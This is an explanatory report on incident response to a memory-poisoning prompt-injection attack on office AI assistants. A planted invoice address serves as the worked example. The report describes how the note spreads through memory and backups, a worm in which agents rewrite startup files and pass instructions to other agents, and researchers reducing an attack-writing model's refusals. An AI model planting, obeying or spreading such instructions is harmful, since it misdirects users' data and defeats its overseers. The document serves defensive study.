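Another common weakness is using a language model to judge whether an attack worked without checking how accurate it is. Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge to guide their search, and checked its verdicts against ordinary code that looked at what the agent had done. The judge never missed a successful attack, but only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that it called successful really were. Relying on it would have more than tripled the reported number of successes. Other judges may miss successful attacks, which is worse because it makes a defence look better than it is. Nasr and colleagues add that attack programs can learn to fool the judge instead of beating the defence.

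Li and colleagues found commercial models too unreliable as judges, so they wrote rules for each case, for example that the agent must send a certain value to a certain address. Two people independently checked 100 random cases and agreed on 97% of the verdicts. A check like this takes little work, and a supplier that uses a model as a judge ought to be able to show something similar.

Attacks in a test may also fail because of the model that writes them. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks for Hofer and colleagues, about 47% of the searches counted in one comparison ended with an empty text or a refusal, because developers train such models not to help with attacks. Some of the injections even included a warning to the target that they were malicious. The researchers changed the setup and cut the share of empty texts and refusals to about 23%. A team that never reads its own test attacks could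 mistake such failures for evidence of a strong defence.

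## Removing planted content and recovering

Suppose the tests missed something. On 12 May an employee notices that a copy of a customer's invoice went to an address she doesn't know. Her assistant's memory contains that address, in a note dated 10 March that came from a stranger's email. Nobody at the firm knows who the stranger is, but the firm can still respond in seven steps:

1. Stop the assistant from taking consequential actions.
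2. Preserve the evidence.
3. Find every copy of the planted content.
4. Trace what the assistant derived from it, such as summaries, notes, skills and messages to other agents.
5. Remove or rebuild that state.
6. Change any credentials the attack may have exposed.
7. Test that the trigger no longer works.

### Stopping the assistant without destroying evidence

Matsuoka would first limit what the agents can do by revoking their credentials, blocking outgoing connections, switching off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and making shared storage read-only. These measures work even before anyone has found the planted content or its trigger. The firm should apply them to all 200 employees' assistants, because others may have saved the same note.

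Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, where participants discussed how an agent can keep acting through other connected services. The office assistant sends mail through the mail server, so the firm has to withdraw the assistant's permission there.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry guide, recommends making forensic copies before containment. Some of its containment measures, including resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation history, destroy evidence, but revoking a permission doesn't. The firm can still stop the assistant first by revoking its permissions at once, then make the copies, and only then change anything the assistant has stored. It also has to pause any program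 that deletes old logs or notes on a schedule.

The copies should include the memory, conversation histories, skills, startup files, tool descriptions and logs, with a record of which model version was running. The firm also needs the model's original outputs, because the model may respond differently if given the same input again. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without records of prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes, it can be hard to prove what happened. In this example, 63 days passed between planting and discovery, so a firm that kept logs for 30 days would have the May session but not the March one.

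Investigators may want an AI tool to help them read all this, but the Coalition for Secure AI warns that such tools can also be attacked. An investigator who asked an ordinary assistant to summarise the stranger's email would repeat the step that planted the note. Any tool they use should have no memory and no way to send anything.

### Finding copies and tracing what came from them

The firm can search its mail server for the email and its assistants' memories for the address. Suppose 14 employees received the email, nine of their assistants read it and six saved a note. The search may miss notes that use different words, so the firm should also check every entry that an assistant wrote while the email was in its context. Provenance labels make these entries easy to find. Without them, the firm has to compare the times of memory writes with the session logs.

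Looking only for misdirected invoices would miss some of the six. *MemSecBench* (2026) describes tests of 310 poisoning cases on 24 combinations of memory system, agent program and model. On average, the agents recalled the malicious content in 76.1% of cases, but it caused the intended harm in only 50.3%. An assistant can therefore store a hostile note for some time without doing anything wrong.

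The firm then has to follow the address from the notes to everything the assistants produced with them:

| Derived item | How it arose | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation summary | A long session included the email | Ends the conversation and quarantines the summary |
| Second memory note | An assistant combined the address with a customer's preferences | Removes the address and checks the rest |
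| Invoice skill | An assistant that could edit its skills added the address | Reinstalls the approved version |
| Contact list on the shared drive | An employee asked for an updated list | Corrects it and checks who has used it |
| Message to a supplier's agent | An assistant passed on the "new" address | Warns the supplier |
| Invoices already sent | The attack worked | Tells the customers concerned |

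Deleting the original note would leave all six in place. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a program that builds a graph from an agent's records, linking memories to later memories and actions. The program follows the links from the faulty entries, keeps anything with independent support from a trusted source, deactivates the rest and reruns the affected work.

In 150 controlled cases, the method corrected the agent's answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a method in which a language model judged what to repair. It kept every harmless memory and made 41.8% fewer model calls. But the failure recurred more often (26.6% compared with 12.1%). After an attack, preventing recurrence matters more than saving a few model calls, so the firm should rerun more of the work than this method does. The researchers also gave the method the faulty memories to start from,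 whereas the firm has to find them.

Tracing depends on records that many agents don't keep. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, found only 27 with any way to roll back changes, and none that reported how well recovery worked or what resources it used. The survey recommends linking every action to the records that justified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that when a program deletes a memory, it should record the reason, the evidence, the later claims and actions that the memory affected, and the recovery steps.

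### Removing or rebuilding the state

The simplest way to remove a poisoned memory is to wipe the whole store, but employees would lose everything useful in it too. *memorywire* (2026) tests seven recovery procedures on a memory containing 30 hostile entries and scores each one as follows:

score = *H*(share of hostile entries removed, share of useful content kept) × resistance to the attack returning

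*H* is the harmonic mean of the share of hostile entries removed and the share of useful content kept, so it is low if either share is low. Wiping the memory and doing nothing both score zero. A procedure that removed every hostile entry but lost half the useful content would score 0.67, even if the attack never came back.

Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the hostile entries were plausible falsehoods. The result favours keeping provenance labels, but it comes from the developers of a labelling tool, who tested only 30 entries. Deletion by source removed all the hostile entries in four of the five classes, but not in the class that mixes hostile content with genuine memories. Somebody at the firm would have to read those entries, such as the note that combines the address with a customer's preferences.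 *MemSecBench* also identifies keeping harmless memories as the main difficulty in selective repair.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories and strengthening harmless ones instead of deleting anything. This may suit vague preferences, but a false invoice address is dangerous even if the assistant uses it only occasionally.

Memory is only part of what the firm has to check. Matsuoka lists the remedy for each place where dormant instructions could sit or act:

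| State | Remedy | In the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and add-ons | Replace with a known-good copy | Change the model if there is evidence of a backdoor in its weights |
| Templates and settings packaged with the model | Reinstall | Do this if the firm runs its own copy |
| Memory, search indexes and saved examples | Rebuild from records whose sources are known | Use the settings page and trusted notes |
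| Startup files | Restore from a signed copy | Use a copy that the assistant can't edit |
| Skills, plugins and hooks | Uninstall, rebuild and change every credential they could reach | Install only versions with an approved hash |
| Emails, documents and pages in use | Clear the context and quarantine the source | End open conversations and remove the email from all 14 inboxes |
| Permissions and the systems they affect | Revoke, reissue and check for damage | Issue new permissions and check contacts, calendars and sent mail |

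Hooks are commands that a program runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Matsuoka cites the Mini Shai-Hulud attack of May 2026, which compromised about 323 software packages and added hooks to the settings of coding agents and editors. The hooks ran the attacker's credential-stealing program again before the user had typed anything. Clearing the conversation or replacing the model would not have removed the hooks.

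### How a backup can restore the attack

The firm might try to save time by restoring the employee's memory from last week's backup. That backup is from 5 May, before anyone noticed the attack, but the hostile note has been in memory since 10 March:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | The nightly backup contains no hostile note |
| 10 March | The assistant reads the email and saves the note |
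| 5 May | The nightly backup contains the note |
| 12 May | The firm discovers the attack, deletes the note and restores the 5 May backup |
| 29 May | The employee asks for the month's invoices, and the assistant uses the address again |

The backup has to predate the planting, not just the first visible harm. The 9 March copy does, but it lacks two months of the employee's genuine preferences. The firm could start from that copy, add later entries that came from the settings page, and quarantine the other later entries until she has checked them. It should also search the March copy for the address, in case an earlier email planted it.

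After its memory is cleaned, the assistant may read the email again if it is still in the inbox, and save another note. A phone that keeps its own copy of the memory could also upload the old note the next time it connects. Matsuoka therefore advises against restoring memory as a single unexamined database, and recommends stopping other agents from synchronising contaminated state with the restored agent. He also recommends keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, because an attack could get an agent to damage any backup the agent can change.

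### When agents reinfect each other

If one assistant writes the false address into a shared document, another can read it there and save it. The address may then spread faster than somebody can clean the assistants one at a time. Matsuoka illustrates this with a group of networked agents, which can write messages or shared data, and a group of more isolated agents, which still read some of what the first group produces. The table gives the average number of new agents that one compromised agent compromises before somebody removes it.

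| Source | Networked, before controls | Isolated, before controls | Networked, after controls | Isolated, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

All these inputs are illustrative, and none comes from a measurement. Before controls, they form the matrix *B*, with rows for the source and columns for the new victims:

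*B* = [0.75, 0.40; 0.55, 0.45]

The spectral radius of this matrix, written ρ, is the factor by which the number of newly compromised agents grows from one round to the next, once the mix of the two groups has settled. If it is above 1, the spread grows, and if it is below 1, the spread dies out. For a matrix [*a*, *b*; *c*, *d*] with no negative entries, it is:

ρ = (*a* + *d* + √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)) / 2

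Before controls, this gives:

(1.20 + √0.97) / 2 = 1.092

After controls, it gives:

(0.47 + √0.0849) / 2 = 0.381

Starting with 100 compromised networked agents shows what the two values mean:

| Round | New compromised agents, before controls | New compromised agents, after controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 43 |
| 2 | 126 | 17 |
| 3 | 138 | 6 |

Before controls, the spread continues because networked agents compromise isolated ones, which then compromise more networked ones. A team that assessed each group separately would miss this loop, and both groups would look safe, because a networked agent compromises on average only 0.75 other networked agents and an isolated agent only 0.45 other isolated ones.

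Each number in the matrix is a product of five things: how often agents make contact, how long a compromised agent stays active, and the chances that the hostile content arrives, works and persists. Isolating messages reduces contact, and faster removal shortens the active time. Quarantining imported content makes hostile content less likely to arrive, and preventing agents from changing their own startup files makes it less likely to persist. Matsuoka's lower figures assume all four controls. If isolation halved every contact rate and the startup file restriction halved every chance of persistence, each entry would fall to a quarter of its value, and the spectral radius would fall from 1.092 to 0.273.

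The calculation assumes a large supply of clean agents, but a firm with 200 assistants would soon run out of them. It also leaves out a stranger who emails all 200 employees directly and so doesn't need the assistants to spread anything.

Some experimental evidence supports isolation. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, a controlled attack in which one message got an agent to change its startup file and pass the instructions to other agents. Across 2,250 trials, 63% of attacks completed the whole sequence, but none did when the agents ran in temporary sandboxes where they couldn't alter the real startup files. Blocking only the harmful command could leave an agent that did no damage itself but still spread the instructions, so the firm shouldn't assume an assistant is clean just because it has stopped misdirecting invoices.

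### New credentials and a test of the trigger

The stranger may have obtained more than invoices, so the firm should list everything that the affected assistants could read and send between 10 March and 12 May, including passwords in emails, reset links and private links to documents. It should replace any credential that could have leaked. The firm revoked the assistants' own credentials at the start. It should issue new ones only after the planted content is gone, because otherwise they could leak the same way.

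Next, the firm tests the trigger in the copy of the assistant that it uses for adaptive tests. It first runs the invoice request with the preserved hostile note in memory, to confirm that the test can reproduce the attack. Then it makes the same request with the repaired memory, after a restart. If the hostile note would still take effect in 42% of sessions, as in the earlier invented example, the chance that ten independent sessions would all look clean is:

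0.58¹⁰ = 0.004, or about 0.4%

Ten sessions are therefore likely to reveal a note that works that often, but they could easily miss one that needs a rare trigger.

*MemPoison* (2026) reports that deleting the known hostile entry and rerunning the retrieval corrected more than 90% of the poisoned responses at each of three difficulty levels. This suggests that deletion usually works once the firm has found the right entry, though some responses remained wrong. A clean answer also doesn't show that the entry is gone. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called MemCut, which separates what an agent retrieves normally from what it could still recover if given the surviving records. The firm should therefore search the stored data as well as test the assistant's behaviour.

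If both checks pass, the firm can restore permissions in stages. It might allow calendar edits first, then mail within the firm, and finally mail to outsiders, with employees approving each message for the first few weeks.

### Sharing content indicators

Other firms may have received the same email. The firm can help them by publishing content indicators, which are details that others can search for without knowing who wrote the email:

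| Indicator | What it catches | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of an email or file | Exact copies | Changes one character |
| Pattern, such as a distinctive phrase | Copies with small edits | Rewords the phrase |
| Address that receives the invoices | Any email that uses the address | Registers another address |
| Page or domain that hosts hostile text | Anything that an agent fetches from there | Moves to another site |

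An attacker can avoid a hash match by replacing "invoices" with "bills", and a language model can produce hundreds of rewordings in minutes. Patterns are still useful because many people copy published attacks. A description such as "an email that asks the assistant to remember a new payment address" still applies after rewording, but a program needs a classifier to recognise matching emails, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

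The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sharing indicators in STIX 2.1, a standard format for threat information, so that other firms' software can read them. It also advises removing personal data before sharing, and notes that the extra work discourages many companies from sharing. Recipients should treat the indicators as untrusted content, since a report that quotes a hostile instruction could affect an AI agent that reads it. Blocking a whole domain can do harm if the hostile text was one comment on a site that employees need.

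### Guidance from official bodies and industry

The Coalition for Secure AI has the most directly useful guidance for this attack. The steps in its memory injection playbook are to isolate the affected session, alert specialists with a copy of the memory, and delete or relabel the hostile records. The full guide also covers forensic copies, testing, and a review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident.

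Official guidance is less complete. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. These include preserving evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before agents resume work. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

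But their definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed. The invoice attack therefore falls outside the definition, although most of the response would be the same. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed.

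*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) puts attacks like this one, including prompt injection and data poisoning, in a category called "AI under attack". The *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November that future work would include updating NIST's main incident-response guide, SP 800-61. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US administration's term for AI.) According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover attacks on AI systems and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. Until NIST publishes the update, firms have to adapt ordinary incident plans. The Cloud Security Alliance says these plans assume that systems behave predictably, flaws can be patched and evidence is in familiar places.

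### What identifying the author adds

Identifying an attacker can reveal other malicious pages that defenders can block or report. After Zscaler found the site with the fake Python documentation, its researchers linked the attacker to a GitHub account. According to SC Media, this led them to ten repositories tied to malicious websites with hidden instructions for AI agents. The sites sought small payments for things like settling copyright disputes and downloading market analyses.

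Zscaler did not need the person's legal name for this. An account is often enough to connect campaigns, and the company that hosts it can remove the content and ban the account. Sometimes the host can act on the content alone. According to Matsuoka, all the malicious skills confirmed in the 2026 study of public skills were removed after the researchers reported them, whether or not they came from the most active skill author. Takedowns and bans interrupt an attacker, but he can usually open another account.

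Prosecution requires a real person to charge, evidence that a court will accept, and usually cooperation between companies or countries. It may stop an attacker who would otherwise continue, and it could also deter others, most plausibly people who expect their victims to recognise them, such as former employees. A stranger who plants text through a disposable account in another country has less reason to fear prosecution.

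Identifying the author matters more when the author may still have access. If the hostile text came from the shared drive, the firm has a good reason to find out who wrote it, because it can't stop all 200 employees from editing documents. If the text came in an email from outside, the sender could write again from a new address even if the firm knew his name.

Mistakes are also easy to make. The email may have come from a hijacked account, and, as Matsuoka points out, the person who benefits may not be the one who planted the instruction. Shared wording can also mislead. Suppose a known attacker is behind 5% of all hostile emails and uses a certain template in 90% of his, while 20% of emails from everyone else use it too. If the firm receives an email with that template, the chance that he sent it is:

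(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.19, or about 19%

A firm that blamed him would usually be wrong, and it might stop looking for other explanations, such as an employee's stolen password.

The Coalition for Secure AI includes attribution in its investigation stage, along with the easier question of whether the attack was targeted. The firm can often answer the easier question from the planted content, and if the attack was targeted, it can increase its monitoring without knowing who the attacker is. It can pass the preserved evidence to the police and the mail provider on the first day, then clean the assistants' memories without waiting for them to identify the sender, which may take six months or never happen.
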